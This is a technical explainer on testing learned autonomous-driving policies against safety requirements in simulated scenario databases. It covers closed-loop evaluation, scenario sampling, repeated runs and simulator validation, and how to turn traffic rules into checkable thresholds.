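# Testing a learned driving model against safety requirements in a scenario database: performance, compliance and robustness

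## What is tested, and what the test needs

A driving policy, also called a driving model, is the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor data and other available information into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and braking. A learned policy is a neural network whose weights have been adjusted by a training algorithm until its output resembles recorded human driving or earns a high reward in simulation. Before the policy is used on the road, engineers can run it through many stored traffic situations in a simulator and check whether the vehicle meets a set of safety requirements in each one. They want to know whether the policy meets the requirements, whether it still meets them in fog, with a noisy sensor or beside a more aggressive driver, and whether it makes progress towards its destination. The first two questions are easy to confuse, but a good result on either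 one doesn't reliably predict a good result on the other.

### Why a learned policy has to drive

An engineer can look up when a hand-written controller brakes by reading its code, but can't do this for a learned policy. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) studies a very small learned policy. It takes in 29 numbers, such as the vehicle's offset from the lane centre and the estimated range of a pedestrian, passes them through two layers of 256 units, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. Even in this policy, the behaviour of stopping for a pedestrian is spread across 73,986 parameters, none of which is a rule by itself.

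Good behaviour in one situation does not guarantee good behaviour in a similar one. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a library of 70 test items built from regulations, the driving systems Garage and UniAD could pass a left turn but did poorly on a right turn. A hand-written rule for turning would probably have handled both correctly or both incorrectly. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) explains that testers often assume smoothness, meaning that a slight change in a scenario changes the outcome only slightly, so one run is evidence about similar scenarios. Learned components weaken that assumption, since a minor change in the input can flip a classification.

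The easiest way to examine a policy's behaviour is replay. The tester feeds recorded sensor data to the policy and compares its output, moment by moment, with what the original driver did. The policy's output does not affect the recording, so if the policy brakes half a second late, the next frame still shows the road from where the human driver had put the car. In closed-loop simulation, the policy's actions change its later inputs. If it brakes late, the vehicle ends up closer to the car ahead, the next frame shows the smaller gap, and the policy has to respond to it.

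An experiment by Irfan and colleagues shows how much the two views can differ. They compressed their policy in several ways and drove the original and nine compressed versions through five tasks, eight runs per task. One compressed version halted correctly at a stop line but, in most runs, never moved again. Another drove over the line in four of the eight runs of the same task, yet its actions matched the original policy's more closely than the first version's did. A third version drove all five tasks successfully but would have failed the same similarity test. This was one tiny policy in a simulator of a miniature town, so the numbers will not carry over to a full-size vehicle, but the mechanism behind them, small errors feeding back into later inputs, is not limited to that setting.

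### From counting miles to choosing situations

The older way to establish safety is to drive many miles and count the crashes. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least that reliable. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles at the US rate. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a committee of the US Congress that the requirement ranges from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, which would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even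 hundreds of years.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. But it collected those miles in service, and miles driven after release cannot inform the decision to release. A retrained policy is also a different function, so the miles driven by its predecessor are, strictly speaking, evidence only about the predecessor.

In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) therefore call distance-based validation economically unacceptable for higher levels of automation and propose deliberately varying the traffic situations instead. Simulation can then concentrate on the brief, difficult situations that a road fleet meets once in many thousand miles, but somebody has to supply them. Road driving includes the real mix of traffic at its real frequencies, whereas a scenario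 suite contains only what its builders put in, and Neurohr and colleagues concede that experts who list scenarios cannot guarantee that the list is complete.

### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Testers first need to know the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions it is built for, including road types, speeds, weather and light. The ODD determines which scenarios belong in the test and how widely their parameters may range. Menzel and colleagues point out that a system for motorways needs scenarios that describe the weather, while one for parking garages may not.

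Within the ODD, the same paper describes scenarios at three levels. A functional scenario describes a traffic situation in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range of values, and may add probability distributions or conditions that relate one parameter to another. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value, and a simulator can run only scenarios at this level.

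In the functional scenario for a motorway cut-in, the vehicle under test drives in its lane, and a slower car from the next lane moves into the gap in front of it. For the logical scenario, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, start from the parameters in UN Regulation 157, the 2021 rules for automated lane-keeping systems: the speed of the vehicle under test and the forward and sideways speed of the other car. They also vary the headway, the time the vehicle under test would need to cover the gap, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, because their 362 cut-ins came from drone recordings of German motorways in which nobody had come close to crashing. At the recorded distances, the simulations would have produced no collisions to study. The table sets out such a cut-in; apart from the headway range, the numbers are illustrative.

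| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the vehicle under test | 20 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Forward speed of the other car | 15 to 30 m/s, always below the speed above | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Headway at the start | 0.2 to 2 s | 0.8 s (a gap of 24 m) |

In the concrete version, the gap closes at 5 metres per second. The other car needs 3.5 seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide, and by then the gap is only 6.5 metres. A policy that does nothing hits the other car after 4.8 seconds.

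"Concrete scenario" has a second use that causes confusion in closed-loop work. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, note that the original definition leaves open whether the term covers the starting conditions of a run or the whole course of events afterwards. They separate the two formally. The starting conditions don't fix how the vehicles behave, and a unique course of events follows only once particular models are chosen for them. Two policies can therefore start from the same concrete scenario and produce very different courses of events. "Concrete scenario" is best kept for the starting conditions. The record of positions, speeds and events in one simulated run is the trace.

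### From scenario to verdict

The evaluation starts with a policy and a scenario database, which is a searchable store of scenarios with details such as road type and weather. It then moves through requirements, runs, traces and scores to a verdict, and often leads to retraining.

Testers first select the scenarios inside the ODD, then attach safety requirements to them. These requirements are checkable statements, fixed before the test, of what the vehicle must or must not do. Neurohr and colleagues, following the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448, call a scenario with pass/fail criteria a test case. De Gelder and Op den Camp try three criteria on their cut-ins. The first is that the vehicle must not collide. The second is that its time to collision, the time until impact if both cars hold course and speed, must stay above 1 second. The third is that the brake threat number, which measures how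 hard it would be to avoid the crash by braking, must stay below 0.8.

Next the simulator runs the policy and writes a trace. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, log each run to a plain file and score it afterwards with separate scripts. If the regulator later changes a criterion, testers can rescore the old files without repeating the runs, provided the files contain the quantities needed for the new criterion.

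To score the example by hand, suppose the policy reacts only when the other car has finished its lane change, at 3.5 seconds, and then brakes like one of the reference drivers in the cut-in study, at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. When braking starts, the gap is 4.75 metres and the time to collision is 0.95 seconds. The gap closes by about another 2.1 metres before the vehicle has slowed to the other car's speed, so they do not crash. The run passes the first criterion, on crashes, but fails the second, on time to collision. The reverse happened in some of the simulations by de Gelder and Op den Camp, where the other car struck the vehicle under test from the side. The other car had never been in front, so the time-to-collision rule did not apply and missed the crash.

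The scores from many runs then have to be combined into one verdict. The obvious measure is the share of runs passed, which Neurohr and colleagues find adequate for a comfort function but doubtful for a safety goal. Further assessment may follow the verdict. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) describes an eight-step procedure designed for Singapore, in which a vehicle that passes the simulated tests is admitted to physical tests. Road approval comes later, and after it the developer uploads driving data that extend the scenario database. When a policy fails, its developers retrain it and the new version goes through the tests again. To compare versions fairly, the criteria must stay the same. Irfan and colleagues fixed all their thresholds before they had any results and ran every version from the same random seeds.

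### Compliance, robustness and task performance

Task performance is how well the policy drives apart from safety, in terms of progress, route completion and comfort. Compliance is whether the policy meets the safety requirements, and in what share of runs. Robustness is how far task performance and compliance hold up under perturbation, when testers deliberately change the scenario, the sensor data or the behaviour of other road users. The baseline for robustness is the nominal run, in which the scenario is run as stored.

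The compressed policy that froze at the stop line committed no stop violations but finished only three of its eight runs on that task, so it complied with the stopping rule but failed on performance. The cut-in scenario illustrates robustness. If the policy reacts at 3.2 seconds instead of 3.5, the lowest time to collision is 1.25 seconds and the nominal run passes. If road spray then delays detection of the other car by 0.3 seconds, the same policy reacts at 3.5 seconds and fails.

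The literature does not use these words consistently. "Performance" often means everything a test measures. Myers and Saigol list five criteria for the performance of a driving system, including never causing a collision and obeying traffic rules, but most of the five are compliance in the sense above. Irfan and colleagues' acceptance checks combine completion, progress, collisions and stop violations into one pass/fail decision, so a reader cannot tell from a "fail" alone whether the vehicle was dangerous or merely stuck.

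"Robustness" is the more misleading word because it has two meanings. In work based on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, it means how far a trace is from breaking a requirement, which is more clearly called the "satisfaction margin". In the cut-in, this margin is 0.25 seconds for the policy that reacts at 3.2 seconds and −0.05 seconds for the one that reacts at 3.5, whose trace breaks the requirement. Both figures come from single runs with nothing perturbed. The 0.25-second margin suggests that the policy can absorb a delay slightly shorter than that, but spray might also stop it from detecting the other car at all, and no calculation on the unperturbed trace would show that. *Safety2Drive* uses "robustness" to mean holding up under perturbation, and assesses it by adding weather corruption and attacks on cameras and laser scanners to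 its test items.

### One rule book, or requirements for each scenario

The requirements can come from one general code or from the scenarios themselves, and Myers and Saigol discuss both. The British developer FiveAI had proposed a "Digital Highway Code", a measurable specification of good driving that would apply across a wide range of scenarios. A general code can score situations that no scenario author foresaw, as well as road driving after release. But it has to be correct in nearly every situation, including those where breaking a rule is justified. Most people accept that a driver may break a traffic rule to avoid a crash, and a code that machines can apply must define when this is allowed. Myers and Saigol expect such a code to need substantial development before anyone can rely on it.

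Requirements written for one scenario are easier to get right because the author knows the circumstances. A cut-in scenario, for example, needs a rule about the car in front but none about roundabouts. However, someone has to write and maintain criteria for every logical scenario. Even within one logical scenario, the correct behaviour can change across the parameter ranges, as when a higher speed makes another driver's reasonable manoeuvre unreasonable. Behaviour that the criteria don't cover also goes unscored, so a policy that avoids the cutting-in car by swerving across the hard shoulder satisfies all three of the criteria above.

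Regulation 157 already combines specific and general requirements. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) find specific requirements in it, such as a following distance, and a general one, that the system cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. They also find soft requirements with no metric, such as keeping a stable course to avoid confusing other drivers. The general requirement still needs scenario-level work. To decide which collisions were preventable, the regulation's method simulates a skilled and attentive driver in the same cut-in and checks whether that driver would have crashed. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) want a single framework to cover both individual scenarios and driving in the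 aggregate, including monitoring after release. Myers and Saigol chose to set requirements per scenario, mainly because that gave testers a usable system sooner.

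## Choosing scenarios from the database and running them

How testers can use a scenario database depends on where its scenarios came from. Some databases contain situations that experts described or that led to accidents, while others contain ordinary traffic recorded by cameras and radars. Testers can tell how often a situation occurs only from continuous recordings of ordinary driving.

### Filling and searching a database

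According to the University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* page, Safety Pool is the world's largest public scenario database for automated driving. A research group at the university manages it, and organisations use it to exchange and benchmark scenarios. Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) report in *scenario.center* that it offers incentives to contributors and stores functional and logical scenarios in a dedicated description language. People or software tag the scenarios so that users can filter them by ODD. However, each logical scenario has its own parameter ranges, so a user who finds two left-turn scenarios can't merge them into one distribution of a parameter such as oncoming car speed.

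The scenario.center database starts from recorded traffic. Its software first finds the intersections on the map and works out how the lanes connect, then divides each vehicle's drive into segments at features of the road. Within each segment it detects events, which are single moments such as a cyclist first coming into view, and "base scenarios", which are relations between two road users over a span of time, such as one following the other. Its developers ran it on inD, a set of drone recordings of four German intersections with 13,499 trajectories, and obtained 7,538 segments, 59,253 base scenarios and over 3.5 million events. They checked 150 base scenarios by hand and found no errors. An error rate of up to 2% is still plausible with a sample of that size, which would mean almost 1,200 wrong labels, and the check can't reveal situations that the software missed.

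Users can filter the database by road type, parameter range or event. They can also search for sequences by drawing a graph of linked boxes, which the software translates into a database query. One example query finds cars that drive straight through an intersection and, in direct succession, follow and close in on the same cyclist or pedestrian.

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar process for StreetWise, the database of the Dutch research organisation TNO. The data can come from instrumented cars, roadside cameras or drones. The cars supply lists of objects with their types, positions and speeds, rather than the underlying camera images and radar signals. These lists take up about a hundredth of the space and don't depend on the make of the sensor. Software detects activities such as braking or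 changing lane, combines related ones into scenarios and adds tags. Position and time link each scenario to a map and to weather records. A user chooses tags, and the search returns every scenario that has all of them.

StreetWise covers everyday driving as well as critical moments, so it also includes data on how many times per hour a scenario occurs and how its parameters are distributed. It cannot provide the images that a camera-based policy would have received, so a simulator has to render them. Cars with only forward-facing sensors also miss some crossing traffic, so that traffic is missing from the database.

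MUSICC, the British catalogue for which Myers and Saigol designed their pass/fail criteria, is a prototype intended for vehicle approval. Few studies compare scenario databases, and not all are neutral. Schuldes and colleagues, who built one of the five databases they compare, report that only Safety Pool and scenario.center include urban scenarios and that only scenario.center can be searched for sequences. Their comparison omits StreetWise and MUSICC.

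Most databases draw on one region and use their own format, so none is likely to cover a whole ODD. The European project SUNRISE addressed this by giving each database an interface to a common layer, so that a user can search all of them from one access point. Op den Camp and de Gelder report that another project, SYNERGIES, is adding measures of how well the returned set covers the ODD, along with a record of each search so that it can be reconstructed later. Without such a record, a retest could use different scenarios without anyone noticing, because the databases keep growing and the same query may return a different set next year. Common access doesn't make the entries comparable. A test suite can include both a cut-in with a measured frequency and one that an expert invented, but only the first can be used to estimate crashes per hour.

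### An adaptive cruise control in recorded traffic

Schuldes and colleagues tested the whole process on an adaptive cruise control, a system that holds a set speed and slows down for traffic ahead. They took some of the scenarios their example query had found, converted them automatically for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran the cruise control in them. The time to collision was lower in the simulation than in the recordings, and they concluded that the cruise control drives more aggressively than the recorded drivers.

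The same steps would work for a learned policy, but without a threshold for an acceptable time to collision, they can only compare a system with human drivers, not determine whether it complies. The cause of the difference is also unknown. The cruise control may follow too closely, or CARLA's model of the car may brake later or more weakly than a real car. Telling these apart would require running the same cruise control in a real vehicle.

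### From a query to a file that runs

The tester first expresses the ODD as tags or filter values, for example motorway, daylight, dry road, and 70 to 130 km/h. The database returns the matching scenarios, grouped by type, with the observed range and distribution of each parameter. The tester draws values from these to create concrete scenarios. Software then writes each scenario to files that a simulator can read, commonly OpenSCENARIO for the road users and OpenDRIVE for the road. Each scenario becomes a test case once the tester adds pass/fail criteria.

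Parameter values are hard to draw because the parameters depend on each other. If a tester draws the two speeds of a cut-in independently, many of the other cars will be faster than the vehicle under test and will pull away. The generator in scenario.center therefore includes causal relations and mathematical constraints between parameters. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out that many studies still assume independence, because the methods for estimating a joint distribution work poorly as the number of parameters grows. They also warn that a correctly formatted file can still describe two cars driving through each other. A tester can catch such errors by briefly watching an animation of the scenario.

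### Sampling by real-world frequency

A tester who draws parameter values as often as they occur on the road can estimate risk. In the StreetWise method, the risk of collision in one type of scenario is

risk per hour = E[*n*] × ∫ *R*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*

where E[*n*] is the expected number of such scenarios per hour of driving, *p*(*x*) is the probability density of the parameter values *x*, and *R*(*x*) is 1 if the simulated run ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. In practice, the tester draws many values from *p* and takes the share of runs with a collision as an estimate of the integral. Suppose a vehicle meets two cut-ins per hour and 3 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins end in a collision. The estimate is 0.006 collisions per hour, or one in about 167 hours. Multiplying each collision by its probability of causing an injury turns this into a risk of injury. Adding up the types of scenario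 gives an upper bound for the whole ODD, because some situations belong to more than one type.

Most of the runs in such a sample are easy, and the tester learns little from them. With importance sampling, the tester instead draws from another density *q* that makes difficult values more likely, and weights each result by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). A headway that appears ten times as often in the sample as on the road then gets a weight of one tenth. The estimate is still correct on average and needs fewer runs, provided that *q* gives enough probability to every region where the policy fails.

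Any weakness in the data also affects the estimate. The StreetWise report gives such an estimate for an adaptive cruise control in three types of scenario, including cut-ins, using different amounts of driving data up to 60 hours. The uncertainty shrank as the data grew, but the method counts only two sources of error, the limited data and the limited number of simulations. The estimate can be wrong even when this uncertainty is small, because the report names other sources of error, including scenarios that the software missed, inaccurate simulation, and roads that differ from those in the data.

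Testers can also use frequency to decide when a scenario is extreme enough to leave out. Regulation 157 refers to "reasonably foreseeable" collisions, and the StreetWise method sets a threshold ε, in occurrences per hour, below which a scenario no longer counts as foreseeable. The parameter range must be wide enough that values outside it occur no more than ε times per hour. For example, if cut-ins occur twice per hour and ε is 0.0001 (my own illustrative numbers), the range must contain all but one in 20,000 cut-ins.

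A second approach, which de Gelder and colleagues describe in their review of metrics, keeps the values that make up 99% of the distribution. At two cut-ins per hour, this leaves out one cut-in every 50 hours, so the choice of rule determines whether the test includes the hardest cases. A few hundred recorded cut-ins contain no direct evidence about the one-in-20,000 case, but TNO's method can extrapolate to it with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to only the largest observed values.

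### Sampling by coverage or by difficulty

A tester can also spread the runs evenly over the parameter ranges instead of following real traffic. This shows where in the ranges the policy fails, including at extreme combinations of values that are rare in traffic. It does not give a failure rate for the road, because the share of failures depends on the limits of the ranges. If a policy fails every cut-in with a headway below 0.5 seconds, an even sample from 0.2 to 2 seconds gives 17% failures. Extending the range to 4 seconds lowers that to 8%, although the policy is unchanged.

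Whether tests "cover" the ODD depends heavily on how coverage is measured. The review by de Gelder and colleagues adopts two conditions for a useful measure. It should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable. The number of simulated runs fails the first condition. Several measures meet both, but one of them considers each parameter separately. With four parameters divided into ten intervals each, ten well-chosen runs can score 100% by covering every interval, even though they test only ten of the 10,000 combinations. Another measure, neuron coverage, is the share of a neural network's units that became active during the tests. It may help find unused parts of a learned policy, but it is of little help in identifying which traffic situations remain untested.

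Even a full grid leaves gaps between its points where a learned policy can fail. Measures of dissimilarity between scenarios help to place the runs well. The simplest measure compares parameter values, which takes little computation but does not account for whether the difference matters to the vehicle under test. Comparing the paths of all road users captures more of the interaction but takes more computation.

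Testers can also pick the most difficult scenarios, using measures such as time to collision or the braking needed to avoid a crash. The review finds no measure that suits every scenario. Testers can use a difficult sample to prove that a failure exists or that one version of a policy handles more hard cases than another, but not to estimate how often failures will occur. An automatic search for failures (a method for measuring robustness) produces an even less representative sample, because it targets the policy's weaknesses. Op den Camp and de Gelder advise testers to include common scenarios too. Otherwise, a policy that handles emergencies but brakes for no reason on an empty road would look good. Testers have to keep part of any sample out of the training data.

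### Generating scenarios from a requirement

A database may contain few or no scenarios in which a particular requirement applies. Many traffic rules have the form "if this situation arises, the vehicle must do that". A run that does not meet the first part, the precondition, gives no evidence about the rule.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) generates scenarios directly from the precondition, written in temporal logic. Its program first lists the distinct ways to meet the precondition. For example, "A or B" becomes three cases: A alone, B alone, or both. For each case, the program places the vehicles in a starting scene and chooses varied routes that should lead to the required situation. During the run, it slows vehicles ahead of the vehicle under test and speeds up those behind, so that they stay close enough to interact.

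The comparison used eight rules from Virginia traffic law and two learned policies, InterFuser and TransFuser++, in one CARLA town in clear weather. STADA produced 80 simulations, four for each of 20 cases. The first baseline placed the same number of vehicles as STADA at random, and the second placed ten times as many. The third, ScenicNL, used a language model to write scenario code from an English description. The table shows how many of the 15 physically possible cases each generator produced.

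| Generator | With TransFuser++ | With InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Random placement, ten times the vehicles | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| ScenicNL | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| STADA | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

STADA needed only 10 to 12 simulations to pass the best level that any rival method reached. The gap to random placement is large and plausible, since random placement doesn't use the rule. The gap to ScenicNL is weaker evidence because its code compiled for only three of the eight rules and it used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model might do much better.

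In one case that STADA missed, the rule required two vehicles to enter an intersection in the same simulation step, which no generator achieved. When Saha and colleagues relaxed the timing, STADA succeeded with both policies, and the relaxed version counts among the 15 cases. Another missed case concerned overtaking through the opposing lane. Neither policy did this on any route STADA gave it, so the rule remained untested. All of these figures measure how often the situation arose, not whether the policies then obeyed the rules.

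RoadLogic, described in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026), starts from a description of the scenario instead of a traffic rule. A user writes, for example, that car 1 starts behind car 2 in the same lane, moves to the lane on its left, and ends up ahead of car 2 in the same lane. RoadLogic translates this into a logic problem on a grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide. A solver finds a sequence of moves, a motion planner turns the moves into drivable paths, and a monitor discards any run that doesn't match the description.

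All 70 runs, ten for each of seven descriptions, matched their descriptions, and most took minutes to produce. But they closely resembled one another, because the solver tends to make a new plan by changing the last step of the old one. Sampling the starting distances and other inputs at random, with 50 attempts per description, made the runs more varied, but some attempts then failed to match the description or ran out of time.

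A run can match a scenario's description without showing the intended manoeuvre. In one "overtake", car 2 moved into the left lane behind car 1, which had never returned to its own lane. This satisfied every line of the description, but car 1 had not overtaken anyone in the intended way. Requiring car 2 to stay in its lane prevents this. The overtake with that restriction caused the most trouble in the test suite, because planning took unusually long and many of the randomised attempts timed out. Bartocci and colleagues let their motion planner drive every car. If a learned policy takes over one of them, it may drive differently, and the overtake may never happen.

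### Replayed and reactive traffic

The same problem affects recorded scenarios. In the simplest kind of run, the other road users repeat their recorded movements exactly, so if the policy brakes where the human driver did not, the car behind drives into it. Counting this as a failure of the policy would be unfair. scenario.center therefore offers a second mode, in which a driver model takes over the other car when a conflict arises, adjusting its speed but keeping it on its recorded path.

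Reactive traffic removes many false collisions but can also remove the conflict being tested. If a careful policy slows down early, for example, the other car merges far ahead of it and the cut-in becomes an ordinary lane change. Scripted traffic can also miss the conflict, since a car that starts its manoeuvre at a fixed time may be in the wrong place when the policy arrives. Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, call this closed-loop drift. They use a program that monitors all the traffic during the run. If the intended conflict is becoming unlikely, the program changes the speed or route of another car, or gives that car's role to a different one.

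Each scenario has three stages. In a cut-in, the other car has to start in the next lane, move in front of the vehicle under test at very close range, and complete the merge 0.5 to 10 metres ahead of it. The researchers tuned four methods on one simple rule-based driver, then tried them on a more assertive driver and a more cautious one. In the cut-in, a learned traffic model and a trigger-based script each completed one stage on average, and a method in which a language model directs the cars completed two. The new method completed all three stages in the cut-in and in the other five scenarios, which included a left turn and a car running a red light.

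A tester who looked only for crashes would have recorded many of the unfinished cut-ins as passes. Rong and colleagues therefore check whether the scenario took place before they assess the policy. Their study was small, and they chose both the stages and the settings of the rival methods. Their method's advantage in exposing failures was also less clear for learned policies. It found an average of 2.5 out of five kinds of failure across two scenarios for the policy SimLingo, against 1.5 for the best rival, but only tied with the best rival for PlanT 2.0 and TFv6.

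Real drivers don't adjust their speed to make a collision more likely, so failures in runs where the traffic does this can't be used to estimate crashes per hour. Comparisons between policies in these runs are more relevant because both policies face the same kind of conflict, but less exact because the traffic around them differs. A realistic driver model is better for estimating risk, even if many of its runs are uneventful.

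### Repeated runs and random seeds

Running the same policy twice in the same scenario can give different traces. Traffic models and some policies make random choices. Fixing the random seed, the starting number of the random-number generator, can reproduce those choices. But the traces may still differ if the simulator and the policy run as separate programs, because a busy computer can delay a steering or braking command by a step or two.

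Such a delay can change a verdict. Saha and colleagues ran CARLA at 20 steps per second, so each step lasts 0.05 seconds. In the cut-in, the policy that reacts at 3.5 seconds missed the 1-second requirement by 0.05 seconds. If its command takes effect two steps earlier, the lowest time to collision is 1.05 seconds and the policy passes. Software engineers call a test flaky when its results change like this. The worst response is to repeat a failed run until it passes, because a policy that fails half the time will then pass almost every test.

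The number of repeats needed depends on the claim. If a policy fails a scenario with probability *q*, it passes *n* independent runs in a row with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Eight clean runs, the number that Irfan and colleagues used per task, are compatible at 95% confidence with a failure probability as high as 31%. To bring this upper limit below 5%, a tester needs 59 clean runs. Repeats with one fixed seed don't count towards the total, since they may all be the same run, but fixed seeds are useful for comparing two versions of a policy under the same random conditions.

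When the aim is to estimate an average over many scenarios, running new scenarios improves the estimate more than repeating old ones. Suppose a tester has *N* runs in total and gives each scenario *k* of them. The variance of the estimated failure rate is (*kB* + *W*)/*N*, where *B* is the variance between scenarios and *W* is the variance between repeats of one scenario. This is smallest when *k* is 1. It therefore makes sense to run each sampled scenario once for the average, and to separately repeat those that have their own requirement or end close to a threshold.

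### When simulators disagree

Moving a scenario file to another simulator can also change the verdict. Schuldes and colleagues found that many programs support only part of the OpenSCENARIO standard and may interpret it differently, so the same file can produce different traffic. They also consider the standard less adequate for urban intersections than for motorways, especially for sideways movement. Starting conditions can also cause differences. RoadLogic starts every car from a standstill to suit simulators such as CARLA, so a cut-in at 108 km/h needs a run-up, during which the policy may choose a speed or position that differs from the file.

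Differences in the physics matter only if they affect the quantity in the requirement. In the cut-in, the policy that reacts at 3.2 seconds passes with a minimum time to collision of 1.25 seconds if the car brakes at 6 m/s². The minimum stays the same with brakes a third weaker. Braking has to fall to 2.5 m/s² before the minimum drops to 1 second and the verdict changes. If the policy reacts 0.25 seconds later, the minimum drops to 1 second and the verdict changes even at full braking. For this requirement, a rough model of the brakes is enough, but the simulator has to reproduce the delays in sensing and computing accurately.

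Two simulators can agree and both be wrong, since they may contain the same simplification. Op den Camp and de Gelder call for track or road tests to validate the simulation, and for documented validation of the models of sensors, vehicles, people and surroundings. They extend this demand to the scenario database and the tools that select and sample from it.

The most direct evidence of a simulator's accuracy comes from running the same policy through the same scenarios in a real vehicle and in the simulator, and comparing the quantity that the requirement limits. If the simulated time to collision is never more than 0.2 seconds too high in the track scenarios, a simulated pass by 0.25 seconds is credible, but a pass by 0.1 seconds is not. The comparison has to include runs near the threshold, because agreement in easy runs is weak evidence of agreement in close ones. Agreement on one requirement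 also doesn't establish accuracy on others. A simulator that gives the policy a perfect list of nearby objects may predict braking distances very well, but it can't show whether a camera-based policy will detect a car through spray.

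## Writing the safety requirements for each scenario

A simulator produces a trace, a list of positions and speeds, which the tester must compare with a requirement to decide whether it passes. Most requirements start as a duty in ordinary language. UN Regulation 157 treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", and British law holds human drivers to much the same standard. A program cannot judge carefulness directly from a trace, so someone has to translate the duty into quantities and limits.

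### The parts of a requirement

The rule on following distance in Regulation 157 is a good example of a safety requirement translated into numbers. In the United Nations text, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must keep a gap of at least its speed multiplied by a minimum time. That time rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the minimum gap is 26.7 metres. Above 60 km/h, the minimum distance in national law applies.

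A tester can check this rule because it has four parts: a condition, a quantity, a threshold and a time window. The rule applies when the vehicle is moving and has another vehicle ahead in its lane. The quantity is the distance between them, and the threshold is the speed times the minimum time. The time window is easy to forget, but it matters when a car cuts in 15 metres ahead at 60 km/h and makes the gap too short through no fault of the vehicle under test. The regulation therefore allows the short gap for a while and requires the vehicle to restore the distance "at the next available opportunity", without harsh braking. Before the first run, the tester has to define "at the next available opportunity" as a number of seconds and "harsh" as a deceleration.

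The table gives three requirements for the motorway cut-in at 108 km/h. De Gelder and Op den Camp tried the 1-second limit, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Requirement | Applies when | Quantity | Threshold | Time window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | the collision is avoidable | contact between the cars | none allowed | the whole run |
| No near miss | the other car is ahead in the same lane and slower | time to collision | at least 1 s | from the lane change until the speeds match |
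| Gap restored | the other car stays in the lane | headway | at least 1.8 s | from 15 s after the lane change |

Changing any cell in the table can change whether a run passes. If the first requirement applied only when the other car was in front, it would miss the side impacts that the time-to-collision rule missed in the cut-in study. As the table stands, a run fails if the time to collision drops below 1 second for even a single simulation step of 0.05 seconds. A tester who wants to ignore such brief dips has to write that into the requirement before seeing any results.

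Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, propose a template with five fields for each driving behaviour: the trigger, the conditions for entering and leaving the behaviour, the objects and events the vehicle has to detect, the metrics, and how the specification changes across the ODD. In their lane-change specification, the vehicle may start only if the time to collision and the time gap in the target lane exceed set minimums. Its sideways acceleration has to stay below a limit during the manoeuvre, which ends when the vehicle is in the middle of the new lane. The minimum gaps are larger in rain, fog and darkness, which a tester can easily overlook when copying a requirement from a dry-road scenario to a wet one. The template leaves the minimums as symbols, and choosing their values is the harder part of the work.

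The template also sorts metrics by the data they need. Black-box metrics need only what an outside observer could measure, grey-box metrics need status data from the driving system, and white-box metrics need its internal data. Black-box metrics suit a learned policy best, because a network that turns camera images directly into steering may contain no variable for "distance to the car ahead". The requirement can instead refer to the true distance, which is available from the simulator.

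Reddy and colleagues similarly limit their criteria to what the vehicle detected, how it responded, its path, and operating data such as the weather. They split "careful and competent" into ten characteristics, including awareness, patience, anticipation and caution. They imagine a spreadsheet with a row for each driving skill, a column for each characteristic, and measurable criteria in the cells. For the skill of obeying a bystander who directs traffic after a crash, the responsiveness cell could contain a response time. One of their examples shows why collision measures alone are not enough, since a vehicle that parks across two spaces endangers nobody but has not parked competently. The thresholds are to come from data on "optimal driving", so somebody must still decide whose driving is optimal.

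Scenario requirements differ from those that safety engineers derive from a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, rate the risk and assign duties to individual components. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a camera system: if moderate rain degrades its obstacle detection, this must not lead to an incorrect estimate of the state of other vehicles. That is a sensible instruction for the camera system's designers, but it sets no threshold for "incorrect" and can't be checked against a trace that contains only positions and speeds. For a scenario test, an engineer would have to turn it into something like a minimum time to collision during a cut-in in the rain.

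### Rules without exceptions and rules with a tolerance

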